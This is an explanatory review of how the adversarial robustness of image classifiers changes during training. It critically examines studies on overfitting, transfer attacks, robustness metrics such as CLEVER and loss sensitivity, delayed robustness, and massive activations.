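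Finally, the evaluator should sweep the budget from zero to a very large value. At zero, robust accuracy must equal accuracy on unmodified images. At an L-infinity budget of half the colour range, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so a classifier on ten equally common classes cannot score above 10%, and a higher measured score means the attack is failing. Intermediate budgets matter because robust accuracy can change quickly between them. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had a robust accuracy of 48.0% at 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. In a study that follows a network through training, the late snapshots need these checks most, because their margins are likely to be largest and a weak attack is most likely to fail unnoticed.

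## What did the direct comparison on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 find?

Pedraza, Déniz and Bueno (2021) ran the most direct test of whether overfitting protects a network, in *On the Relationship between Generalization and Robustness to Adversarial Examples*. They trained the same network design on each dataset, once normally and once so that it overfitted heavily, and tracked its response to adversarial images epoch by epoch. They report that overfitting made the networks more robust, and regard this as another case of the trade-off between fitting and generalisation. However, most of their measurements do not show how hard the overfitted networks were to attack.

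The idea goes back to the 2019 conference paper by Deniz, Vallez and Bueno, which the group followed with an article in 2020. According to Pedraza and colleagues, the 2020 article reported that overfitted networks were more robust and less accurate on new images, but it covered only the first and last epochs and included no normally trained networks for comparison. Pedraza and colleagues set out to fill both gaps.

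They also wanted to hold the architecture fixed. An earlier study of ImageNet networks, which they cite, had found that simpler and less accurate architectures such as AlexNet and MobileNet were more robust than Inception or DenseNet. Following one network through training avoids comparing different architectures.

### How the experiment worked

Pedraza and colleagues used LeNets, a small and early network design. They split each training set into five equal folds. In each run, they trained on four folds and used the remaining one for validation (checking accuracy on images outside the training data), so that each fold served once for validation. Each run therefore had 40,000 training images on CIFAR-10 but only 4,000 on STL-10.

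In the normal regime, training lasted 35 epochs. Training and validation accuracy rose together, though the gap between them was wider on STL-10. The overfitted regime used the same architecture but raised the learning rate to 0.0024. Training accuracy levelled off at roughly 90% to 100%, while validation accuracy began to fall after about the fifth epoch, a pattern referred to here as heavy overfitting.

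In each run, the researchers chose the snapshot with the best validation accuracy and attacked it with CW, FGSM and PGD, using test images that it classified correctly. They then tested the snapshots from all the other epochs on the same altered images. An epoch's attack success rate is the share of these images that its snapshot misclassifies.

The attacks were untargeted, and CW ran at its lowest confidence setting, where an adversarial image only just crosses the decision boundary. FGSM and PGD had an L-infinity budget of 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

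The chosen snapshot was usually the last one, epoch 35, in the normal regime and one from epochs 5 to 10 in the overfitted regime, before most of the overfitting had happened. Pedraza and colleagues defend reusing the images by arguing that adversarial images should transfer well between snapshots because they all share one architecture. They also tracked CLEVER, loss sensitivity and empirical robustness through training, none of which depends on transferred images.

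### The reported results

| | Normal regime | Overfitted regime |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot that supplied the adversarial images | usually epoch 35 | usually epochs 5–10 |
| CW success rate during training | climbs with test accuracy | settles at about 50–60% |
| FGSM and PGD success rates | consistently high | consistently high |
| CLEVER on STL-10 | 0.4–1.0 | 1.0–5.0 |
| Loss sensitivity on CIFAR-10 | 0.6–1.4 | 2.0–9.0 |
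| Empirical robustness on CIFAR-10 | nearly constant, slight fall | nearly constant, slight rise |

Pedraza and colleagues consider CW the most informative attack. In the normal regime, its success rate was low in the early epochs and rose as the network became more accurate on test images. They disregard the first few epochs, when the networks were still unstable. In the overfitted regime, the success rate did not rise like this on either dataset. They conclude that better generalisation makes a network more vulnerable to changes very close to the original image, and that overfitting prevents this.

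On CIFAR-10, CLEVER scores rose slightly in the normal regime. The overfitted networks had similar scores, with a larger spread between runs. The two regimes clearly differed only on STL-10, where the overfitted networks' scores climbed steeply in the last epochs.

They also measured the size of the changes that each attack made. The table gives the mean L2 distance between original and altered images, with the standard deviation:

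| Dataset and attack | Normal regime | Overfitted regime |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.43 ± 0.48 | 0.49 ± 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 8.93 ± 0.48 | 8.64 ± 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 8.10 ± 0.57 | 7.62 ± 0.45 |
| STL-10, CW | 0.97 ± 1.42 | 0.82 ± 2.37 |
| STL-10, FGSM | 26.41 ± 1.39 | 26.04 ± 1.47 |
| STL-10, PGD | 23.37 ± 1.17 | 23.32 ± 1.29 |

The CW distance is slightly larger in the overfitted regime on CIFAR-10 and slightly smaller on STL-10. If overfitting moved the decision boundary away from the images, the distance should increase on both datasets.

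### How a weaker network can look stronger

Suppose an image has only two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the original image is at (0, 0). The attacker computes the change against the source snapshot, which gives the correct answer as long as $x_1$ is below 1. The snapshot's decision boundary is the line $x_1 = 1$, at a distance of 1 from the original image. The shortest attack goes straight toward the line and stops just beyond it, at (1.01, 0).

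Training continues, and the boundary moves. A later snapshot gives the correct answer as long as

$$0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 < 0.7$$

Because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, the number on the right is the distance from the origin to the new boundary. The distance has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, so the later snapshot is less robust. But the old adversarial image gives $0.6 \times 1.01 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.606$, which is below 0.7, so the later snapshot classifies it correctly. An evaluator who tries only the old image would conclude that robustness had improved.

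A fresh attack finds the weakness at once. It moves in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is the shortest way to the new boundary, and succeeds at (0.426, 0.568):

| Altered image | L2 distance from the original | Source snapshot's answer | Later snapshot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 0) | 1.01 | wrong | correct |
| (0.426, 0.568) | 0.71 | correct | wrong |
| (1.2, 0) | 1.20 | wrong | wrong |

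The attack in the last row overshoots. It moves in the old direction, which is a poor one for the later snapshot, but goes far enough to cross both boundaries. This would explain why FGSM and PGD images fooled snapshots throughout training while many CW images stopped fooling them. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM changes were about 20 times as long as the CW changes.

For straight boundaries, the condition for a successful transfer is simple. Let $d_s$ be the length of the change made for the source snapshot, $d_t$ the distance from the original image to the later snapshot's boundary, and $\phi$ the angle between the shortest routes to the two boundaries. The old image fools the later snapshot only if

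$$d_s \cos\phi > d_t$$

In the example, $\cos\phi$ is 0.6. If it were 0.1, the old image would fail against a boundary only 0.11 away, a ninth of the original distance. A falling success rate can therefore mean that the boundary has moved away, turned, or both. New attacks would distinguish these cases, but Pedraza and colleagues ran CW only against the selected snapshots. They remark that small changes in the decision boundary can be enough to make a CW image fail.

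Something like this reversal occurs in real networks. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained ResNet-18 networks, a larger and more modern design than LeNet, on CIFAR-10 at different learning rates. They tested each network with adversarial images made on a group of ten other networks, and also with Square Attack applied directly to the network under test, allowing 500 queries. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255 and used 1,000 test images. The table shows four of the 15 learning rates for single networks:

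| Learning rate | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy, transferred attack | Robust accuracy, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The network with the lowest learning rate is the most robust of the four against transferred images but the least robust against Square Attack. The ten source networks that produced the transferred images had default settings, including a learning rate of 0.1, so the images worked best on networks trained in a similar way.

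Zimmer and Karame explain the pattern by smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. A less smooth network's gradients tend to point in different directions from those of the source networks, which hinders transfer. Its adversarial images can also lie closer to the original images, which helps a direct attack. These networks differed in learning rate, not training time, so the experiment does not show whether the LeNets became more or less robust. It does show that testing networks on transferred images can rank their robustness in the wrong order.

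### Does the choice of snapshot explain the CW curves?

An adversarial image should work best on the snapshot the attacker made it for, and somewhat less well on snapshots with more distant weights. In the normal regime, the images came from a snapshot at the end of training. Each later snapshot was closer to that one, so the success rate would tend to rise even if robustness never changed. In the overfitted regime, the images came from a snapshot near the beginning, and the network spent most of its training moving away from it, so the success rate should be high early on and lower afterwards.

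Pedraza and colleagues report roughly these curves. They note that success rates in the overfitted regime were highest at the epoch that supplied the images. That epoch differed between folds, which probably blurred the peak in the averaged curve and would explain the larger spread they saw in some early epochs.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, give some support for this explanation. They made adversarial images on snapshots of a network from the three preceding epochs of its adversarial training, then tested them on the current snapshot. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the images scored above 0.93 on two measures of transfer, which compare their effects on the source and target snapshots. Images transferred less well between separately trained networks. The paper also warns that weights change drastically early in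 training, so perturbations from early epochs tend to be useless later, and its method periodically discards old ones. These results come from adversarial training, but the same drift could easily occur in standard training.

Drift cannot fully explain this, though. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained two ResNet18 networks separately on CIFAR-10. They made adversarial images by attacking every third epoch of one network, from 1 to 88, and tested them on the same epochs of the other. Images from epochs 20 to 40 worked well on almost every epoch of the second network, and better than images from later epochs. Miller and Vosoughi had expected images to work best on the matching epoch.

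This is evidence against a simple rule that adversarial images made early in training stop working as training continues. But the attack, which was related to PGD, could change every colour value by up to 0.05, or nearly 13/255, so its images probably went well past the source network's decision boundary. A CW image made at the lowest confidence setting barely crosses that boundary. The two networks also started from separate weights, so epoch 30 of one was not an earlier stage of the other. Neither this experiment nor the one by Zheng and colleagues tracks minimal CW changes through a single run of standard training.

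Miller and Vosoughi also raise a problem with choosing the source model by its performance on validation images. In another test, they attacked a fixed ResNet18 with images made on a separately trained ResNet18. The same attack left 22.4% accuracy when the images came from the snapshot with the lowest validation loss, but only 2.2% when they came from the best intermediate epoch. The target's robustness can't explain the difference, because the target was the same in both cases.

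In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) show that transfer can closely follow the training schedule. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, cutting the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 50 and 100, and tested adversarial images made at each epoch on ten fully trained networks. On all ten, the success rate was highest for images from epochs 51 to 55, just after the first cut. Moving the cut to another epoch moved the peak with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak.

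*On the Relationship between Generalization and Robustness to Adversarial Examples* uses a different learning rate and source epoch for each regime, so the adversarial images may have been stronger in one regime than in the other, regardless of how robust the targets were. Swapping the sources would help, with CW images made at epoch 5 of a normal run and at epoch 35 of an overfitted one. If the success rate peaked near the source each time, the curves would mostly reflect transfer. Running a new CW attack on every snapshot would be better still.

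The published success rates probably overstate the effect of the CW perturbations on the overfitted networks. The source classified all the attacked images correctly, but a later snapshot may misclassify some of them even without a perturbation, and these mistakes count as attack successes. Because the overfitted networks were losing accuracy on new images, part of the 50–60% is probably ordinary error. Testing each snapshot on the unmodified versions of the same images would show how much.

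### What the distances measure

The CW distances may avoid the transfer problem, because the attack computed them directly against a network, but they describe only the selected snapshots. The figure of 0.49 for CIFAR-10 comes from overfitted runs at their best validation accuracy, usually at epochs 5 to 10. The comparison with 0.43 is therefore between networks after 35 epochs of normal training and networks after a few epochs at a high learning rate, and neither group was heavily overfitted.

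The mean distances are also hard to interpret. A distance cannot be negative, so a mean of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 2.37 implies a few very large values. If nine out of ten images needed a change of 0.3 and the other needed 5, the mean would be 0.77 and the standard deviation about 1.4, but the median would be only 0.3. The median would have been more informative here, because the mean can rise when a few images become much harder to attack even if most become easier.

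The reported standard deviations also don't show how much the mean distance varied between training runs. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers is at most about 2.24 times their mean, but for CW in the overfitted regime, the reported deviation is 2.3 times the mean on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 times on STL-10. The deviations must therefore describe differences between individual images, not between the averages of the five folds. With thousands of images, the averages could still be precise for the networks that Pedraza and colleagues trained, but another five runs might give different averages.

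The distances should not be compared with L2 distances from other studies either, because the calculation seems to have used one value per pixel instead of three. If FGSM changed all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3, the L2 distance would be 16.6, or perhaps 15 after clipping values to the valid range. The reported mean is 8.93, close to what one would expect from 1,024 values, one per pixel. The STL-10 figures fit the same pattern.

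Pedraza and colleagues write that, on CIFAR-10, attacks in the overfitted regime needed less perturbation and changed fewer pixels. Their L2 distances support this for FGSM and PGD but not for CW. However, the FGSM and PGD distances are weak evidence about robustness because they mostly reflect the perturbation budget.

### Three scores that disagree

The CLEVER scores on STL-10 are the study's most impressive evidence for greater robustness. They do not depend on transferred images, and they rise by much more than they do in the normal regime. But CLEVER's estimated lower bounds can be too high.

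The CW distances give some reason to suspect this. The overfitted networks' CLEVER scores on STL-10 start at about 1.0, above the average distance of 0.82 at which CW found adversarial images on the selected snapshots. This check is rough because it compares averages, and counting all three colour values could raise the CW figure to about 1.4. There are no CW distances for the last epochs, where CLEVER reached 5.0.

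Weng and colleagues used a sampling radius of 5.0, and a score cannot exceed the radius. Pedraza and colleagues do not state their radius, but if it was the same, a score of 5.0 may only mean that the calculation reached its limit. They also do not say whether they computed the scores from logits or probabilities, and growing confidence could inflate scores based on probabilities.

By loss sensitivity, however, the overfitted networks seem to have become more fragile. It rose to between 2 and 9 in the overfitted CIFAR-10 networks, compared with at most about 1.4 in the normal ones. An input change of length 0.1 can raise the loss by about 0.14 at a sensitivity of 1.4, and by about 0.9 at a sensitivity of 9.

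Pedraza and colleagues instead interpret the rise as confirmation that the networks had memorised individual images. Both readings could be true, since a network could memorise its training images and also become more fragile. But a confident network's average loss sensitivity depends heavily on the images it gets wrong, and the overfitted networks got more new images wrong. The rise is therefore weak evidence of fragility, and certainly not evidence of robustness.

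Of the study's measures, empirical robustness comes closest to a fresh attack on the late snapshots, because it is computed by running FGSM on the network being scored. It rose during overfitting and fell during normal training, consistent with the paper's conclusion, but both changes were small. The overfitted networks' growing confidence could also have weakened FGSM and so raised their scores.

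### A high learning rate in place of long training

Pedraza and colleagues produced heavy overfitting by raising the learning rate while keeping the number of epochs fixed. They say that training for longer would have required too much computation, and they expected a high rate to behave much like a long run at a low rate. The accuracy curves do show heavy overfitting, but two networks with the same accuracy can have very different decision boundaries, and the learning rate itself affects those boundaries.

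The difference may come from sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Gubri and colleagues found that sharpness dropped abruptly when they cut the learning rate, then slowly increased as training continued. Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work in which higher learning rates led to less sharp solutions, and they link these solutions to smoother behaviour in image space. If both patterns held for the LeNets, a higher learning rate would reduce sharpness and a longer run would increase it.

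The learning rate might even account for a real gain in robustness. In Zimmer and Karame's experiment, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.1 doubled robust accuracy under Square Attack and also raised accuracy on unmodified images, so generalisation did not suffer. We can't assume the same numbers for LeNet, but a study of overfitting needs to separate its effect from that of the learning rate. It could keep the learning rate fixed and train for longer, or compare networks with the same learning rate that differ only in whether they overfit.

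This also weakens the case for a general trade-off, because *On the Relationship between Generalization and Robustness to Adversarial Examples* compares two training regimes that differ in several ways. Even if fresh attacks confirmed that the overfitted LeNets were harder to fool, it would still be unclear whether the loss of generalisation contributed to their robustness.

### The FGSM and PGD budget

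FGSM and PGD fooled the networks throughout training in both regimes, so these results give no evidence that overfitting helps. We can learn little else from them, because the attack budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that Rice and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can turn every colour value between 0.2 and 0.8 into the same grey. The attacker can also raise the darkest values to 0.3 and lower the brightest to 0.7, which leaves a picture that ran from black to white with at most two fifths of its contrast.

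Ordinary networks are unlikely to withstand a perturbation budget of 0.3, so two snapshots could both fail at that level even if they differed considerably at 2/255 or 8/255. Pedraza and colleagues recognise that these attacks produced images far from the originals, which is partly why they rely on CW. Smaller budgets would have made FGSM and PGD a useful check, especially with new adversarial images generated for each snapshot.

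### What survives

Pedraza and colleagues found that CW images made to fool a network early in an overfitted run fooled later snapshots of that network only 50–60% of the time. This held on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, over five folds each. It is good evidence that the decision boundary near these images changed during overfitting.

An attacker who had only an early snapshot of the network and used the smallest changes that fooled it would have had limited success against the final network. But an attacker could use larger changes, and the FGSM and PGD images from the same early snapshots still worked against the final network, although with a very large perturbation budget.

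It is not known whether the late networks were harder to attack directly. CLEVER on STL-10 and empirical robustness on CIFAR-10 suggest they may have been, but loss sensitivity suggests the opposite. The study does not seem to have been independently replicated. Miller and Vosoughi's epoch-by-epoch experiment has the most similar design, but it predates the study, uses two separately trained networks and includes no heavily overfitted networks.

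## How does robustness change during standard training when every snapshot is attacked afresh?

Pedraza and colleagues tested most snapshots on adversarial images made for a different snapshot, so their experiment could not show whether the networks became harder to attack as they trained. Other researchers have attacked each snapshot afresh, with conflicting results. On CIFAR-10, one group saw robust accuracy fall by 30 to 50 percentage points as networks learned. Another saw it rise almost to the level of ordinary accuracy after very long training. A third found that the distance to the decision boundary tended to grow once a network had fitted its training set.

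These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different stages of training. The most striking rise in robustness also depends on a weak attack.

### Why the boundary can move either way

Training on the cross-entropy loss rewards larger logit margins on the training images. It puts no direct penalty on the gradient with respect to the pixels. The distance to the decision boundary is roughly the margin divided by the norm of its gradient, so it depends on which of the two grows faster. Suppose that an image has a margin of 4 early in training and a margin of 12 later:

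| Snapshot | Logit margin | Gradient norm | Estimated L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Late, much steeper | 12 | 40 | 0.3 |
| Late, logits merely rescaled | 12 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Late, only somewhat steeper | 12 | 24 | 0.5 |

If the estimates are exact, an attack with an L2 budget of 0.35 fails on the early snapshot and succeeds on the much steeper late one. The three late snapshots have the same margin, so confidence alone would not distinguish them.

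Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, use a notation that separates rescaling from real change. They consider networks built from ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. Without bias terms, such a network can be written as

$$f_W(x) = \rho\, f_V(x)$$

where $\rho$ is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, and $f_V$ is the same network with every matrix scaled to norm 1. Doubling all the weights in a five-layer network multiplies $\rho$ by 32, which only rescales the logits. To move the boundary, training has to change $f_V$.

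Theory gives some reason to expect long training to improve robustness. Xu and colleagues cite earlier results that training on losses such as cross-entropy tends, in the limit, to maximise the margin on the training set after this kind of normalisation. In a fully connected network with two classes, the output of $f_V$ cannot change by more than 1 per unit of L2 distance, so the normalised margin is a lower bound on an image's distance to the decision boundary. But the true distance may be far larger than this bound, and could shrink while the bound grows. The results also concern training images, whereas robust accuracy is usually measured on new ones.

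### Robust accuracy falls while networks learn

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*, trained a small four-layer network, a ResNet and a GoogleNet on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST. They tracked each network's robust accuracy during training under six gradient-based attacks, including FGSM, PGD and SparseFool, which changes only a small fraction of the input values. The attack size was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST.

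On CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose to about 60% for the small network and nearly 90% for the other two, while robust accuracy fell by roughly 30 to 50 percentage points. On MNIST, robust accuracy fell by only 10 to 15 points. One trained CIFAR-10 network classified 89.37% of unmodified test images correctly, but only 9.39% after a single FGSM step.

Faulty attacks probably don't explain this decline. If the model's growing confidence had weakened the gradients, the attacks would have failed more often on late snapshots, and measured robust accuracy would have risen. The early figures could still be somewhat too high.

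However, the decline happened while the networks were getting better at classifying new images, so it reflects learning rather than heavy overfitting. A network that labels every picture "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 test images and stays right on all of them under any attack. To do better, it has to react to differences between pictures. An attacker can exploit some of those reactions, which may explain part of the decline.

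### Is there an uncertainty principle?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to a law that resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. They take the loss as a function of the input and rescale it into a function $\psi$ whose square integrates to one. For each input value $x_i$ they then derive

$$\sigma_{x_i}\,\sigma_{p_i} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\sigma_{x_i}$ is the spread of the loss along that input when $\psi^2$ is treated as a probability density, and $\sigma_{p_i}$ measures how steeply $\psi$ varies. They associate a small $\sigma_{x_i}$ with accuracy and a large $\sigma_{p_i}$ with vulnerability. On this reading, a network has to give up robustness to become more accurate.

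One illustration uses points in a plane, each labelled by which side of a line it lies on. In results averaged over five random starts, the transition between the two classes became steeper over 500 epochs, $\sigma_x$ fell, $\sigma_p$ rose and robust accuracy declined.

But rescaling the logits steepens the transition without moving the boundary, so sharpening alone cannot lower true robust accuracy.

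The inequality is also of little use for judging particular networks. Its right-hand side is 1/2 for every network, regardless of accuracy, so accuracy and robustness could still rise together. The inequality also fails unless the loss meets certain conditions at the edges of the input space. For example, if the loss is constant on inputs between 0 and 1, its slope is zero, so the product is zero, which is less than 1/2.

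Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that architecture, optimisation and the dataset may affect vulnerability independently, and that the bound is intractable to calculate for a modern network. The principle seems more useful as an analogy than as an explanation, and the measured decline in robustness does not depend on it.

### The floor at 8/255

Once robust accuracy is close to zero, it can hardly fall further, and a small improvement in robustness may not raise it. This floor effect makes 8/255 a poor perturbation budget for comparing late snapshots from standard training.

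Mirsadeghi (2026), in *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off between natural accuracy*, reports how low the floor is. The experiments used ResNet-18 and a larger relative, WRN34-10, on CIFAR-10 and other image datasets. At 8/255, networks under standard training had the following average results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 60.72% |
| FGSM | 4.81% |
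| PGD, ten steps | 0.65% |
| AutoAttack | 0.40% |

Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy averaged 0.98% for the best snapshots and 0.45% for the last ones, more than a twofold difference but only about half a percentage point. Under FGSM, the averages were 8.22% and 5.42%. This gap is larger, but it mostly involves images on which a stronger attack would have succeeded.

A small example shows what a single budget can hide. Suppose that training doubles the minimal perturbation of five images, measured in steps of 1/255:

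| | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal perturbations | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6, 3.6 |
| Robust accuracy at 1/255 | 40% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 0% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 0% |

The late snapshot is twice as robust when measured by the size of the minimal perturbation, but testing only at 8/255 would show no change. For networks with standard training, it is more informative to test at budgets around 1/255 or to measure the minimal perturbations. The 8/255 budget works better for adversarially trained networks, such as Mirsadeghi's baseline, which kept an average robust accuracy of 24.68% under AutoAttack.

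The floor also limits what we can learn from Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Their networks started well above it, so the decline is easy to see. Once the networks reached the floor, the decision boundary could have moved closer to the images or farther away with little effect on the curves.

### A late rise

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) report a very different curve in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. In grokking, a network starts to classify new data correctly long after it has fitted its training data. Humayun and colleagues describe a similar delay for adversarial images, which they call delayed robustness.

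Their main example is a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, a standard component discussed below. Throughout training, they used PGD to make new adversarial versions of the test images. The network began to resist the attack after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, its robust accuracy was almost as high as its accuracy on unmodified images.

The equivalent number of epochs depends on the batch size. With 64 images per batch, one of the sizes that Humayun and colleagues tried on this kind of network, 10,000 steps are about 13 epochs and 200,000 steps are about 256. With 512 images per batch, they are about 100 and 2,000 epochs.

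They saw similar late rises in robustness in smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. A fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits also began to resist attacks after about 10,000 steps. In their experiments, wider networks and larger batches made the rise happen earlier.

If delayed robustness is as strong as the PGD curves suggest, standard training can nearly close the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. That gap was still about 40 points for the adversarially trained network in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Such a large effect would be very surprising because the standard training objective does not account for attacks, so the claim needs a strong test.

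The PGD attack was fairly weak. It used L-infinity budgets of 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20, which range from just under 8/255 to 51/255. On every dataset except MNIST, it took ten steps of 0.0156, or about 4/255. Ten steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the original image cannot use the full budget of 0.16 or 0.20. At a budget of 0.03, the attack can reach the limit in two steps, but the search is coarse because each step is about half the budget.

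Gradient masking is the more serious worry. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained far past interpolation without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, so their logit margins may have grown large enough to produce such a late rise. Humayun and colleagues also found that raising the weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed the rise on MNIST. Masking could explain this delay too, since smaller weights limit how much the logits grow.

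### Local complexity and region migration

Humayun and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Each ReLU neuron is off for some inputs and on for others, and the border between them runs through the space of possible pictures. Together, the borders of all neurons divide this space into regions. Within a region no neuron switches, so the whole network is a simple linear formula there:

$$f(x) = A_\omega x + b_\omega \qquad \text{for } x \text{ in region } \omega$$

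Local complexity estimates how many borders pass close to a picture. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose 25 perpendicular directions at random and move a distance $r$ both ways along each, which gives 50 points around the picture. The usual value of $r$ is 0.005.
2. Run all 50 points through the network.
3. Count the neurons that are on for some of the points and off for others, and add up the counts over the layers.

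For example, moving a picture with two values, (0.5, 0.5), by 0.005 each way along each axis gives four points. A neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1.002$ gives 0.003 at two of them and −0.007 at the other two, so it counts. A neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2 - 1.2$ is negative at all four, so it does not count.

In the typical run, local complexity falls, rises until the network has roughly fitted its training data, then falls again. Humayun and colleagues call the last phase region migration, because the regions' borders move away from the training and test images and gather near the decision boundary. They checked this in a fully connected MNIST network by drawing the exact regions on a flat slice of the input space. Two areas near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, compared with 33,273 and 32,018 in two areas of the same size farther away.

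The second fall always came before the rise in robustness, which makes the measure an interesting signal, and the measure does not depend on an attack. But an input in a large linear region can still be close to the decision boundary. If the margin is 4, its gradient norm is 10 and no neuron switches along the path, the boundary is only 0.4 away.

Region migration could also make an image look safer than it is. Humayun and colleagues found the steepest slopes near the decision boundary. Suppose the margin at an image is 12 and initially falls by 10 per unit of distance. At that rate, the boundary would be 1.2 away. If the slope increases to 60 after a distance of 0.1, the margin reaches zero at 0.28.

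Local complexity also describes only a tiny part of the space that the attacker can search. The 50 points it uses are 0.005 away from the image, whereas a full L-infinity change of 0.03 to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 1.66, over 300 times as far.

Batch normalisation seems to matter a great deal. When Humayun and colleagues added it to their CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's input so that its average over a batch of images is zero before a learned adjustment. A ReLU neuron switches at zero, so this tends to keep its border in the middle of the data. Humayun and colleagues cite a proof that batch normalisation places the borders as close to the training data as possible.

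Standard ResNets include batch normalisation. If Zhang and colleagues kept it, this could be one reason they saw no late recovery, although their training may also have been too short. Either way, one should not expect delayed robustness at this strength from an ordinary modern image classifier.

### Do stronger attacks confirm the rise?

Humayun and colleagues report that robustness to AutoAttack also increased in the late phase. This is evidence that masking is not the whole explanation, because AutoAttack includes attacks that still work when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. But robustness can rise much less under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the increase does not establish that robust accuracy nearly caught up with ordinary accuracy.

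Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect again, using AutoAttack throughout. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18 without batch normalisation and ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer that processes each image as a sequence of patches. Robust accuracy again rose late in training. The transformer's layer normalisation, which is related to batch normalisation but works on one example at a time, did not prevent the rise.

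The budget, however, was 0.0025, or about 0.64/255, which is less than one step on the usual colour scale and a twelfth of the smallest budget that Humayun and colleagues used. A budget this small avoids a floor effect and is a reasonable choice for detecting a change, but the result confirms delayed robustness only at this scale and does not show whether any remains at 8/255.

The attack was also a short version of AutoAttack, with ten steps and five restarts for each of the gradient-based parts and 2,000 queries for Square Attack. Ten steps give Auto-PGD little time to adjust its step size. Fahradyan and colleagues are right that their attack guards against masking better than PGD alone, but the true robust accuracy may still be lower than measured.

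They connect the rise to massive activations, a handful of numbers inside a network that become far larger than the rest. In their ResNet18 these reached about 15,000. The proposed mechanism follows from the formula for the distance between a layer's input $h$ and the border of a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot h + b|}{\|w\|}$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (1, -0.7)$, the distance is 0.04. If the first entry of $h$ grows to 1,000, the distance becomes about 599. A single huge entry can therefore move the input away from the borders of many neurons. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, a large enough activation keeps a ball around the original input free of these borders. The proof covers only the borders where neurons switch, so it gives no minimum distance to the decision boundary.

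To test the mechanism, they set the largest activations to zero in trained networks. Because this also damages ordinary accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of predictions that the attack leaves unchanged, whether right or wrong. The results for ViT Tiny were:

| Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
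| Four largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Four at random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |

Removing the four largest activations made the predictions less stable and brought borders back toward the images, while removing four random ones had almost no effect. This supports a causal link between massive activations and region migration. The link to robustness is less certain, because removing the largest activations also lowered ordinary accuracy by 12.5 points, and a damaged network may be easier to attack for other reasons.

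Robust accuracy cannot have been higher than the 39.84% in the first row, because an image that stays correctly classified under attack also counts as consistent. If this test used the same budget of 0.0025 as the training curves, an attacker could change most of the trained transformer's answers by moving each colour value less than one step. This contrasts sharply with the near-complete robustness of Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18 at budgets of 0.03 and above, although the architectures differ.

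### Training beyond zero error

Measuring distances avoids having to choose a budget. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) did this for seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. They trained a VGG network, a ResNet and a DenseNet on each, giving 21 combinations. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others.

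They were interested in what happens after the network has fitted its training labels. They call this the terminal phase and date it from the epoch when training accuracy reaches 99.9% (99.6% on ImageNet). In each combination, they ran DeepFool on 100 test images at successive snapshots and averaged the length of the change divided by the length of the image:

$$\text{average of } \frac{\|r(x_i)\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2}$$

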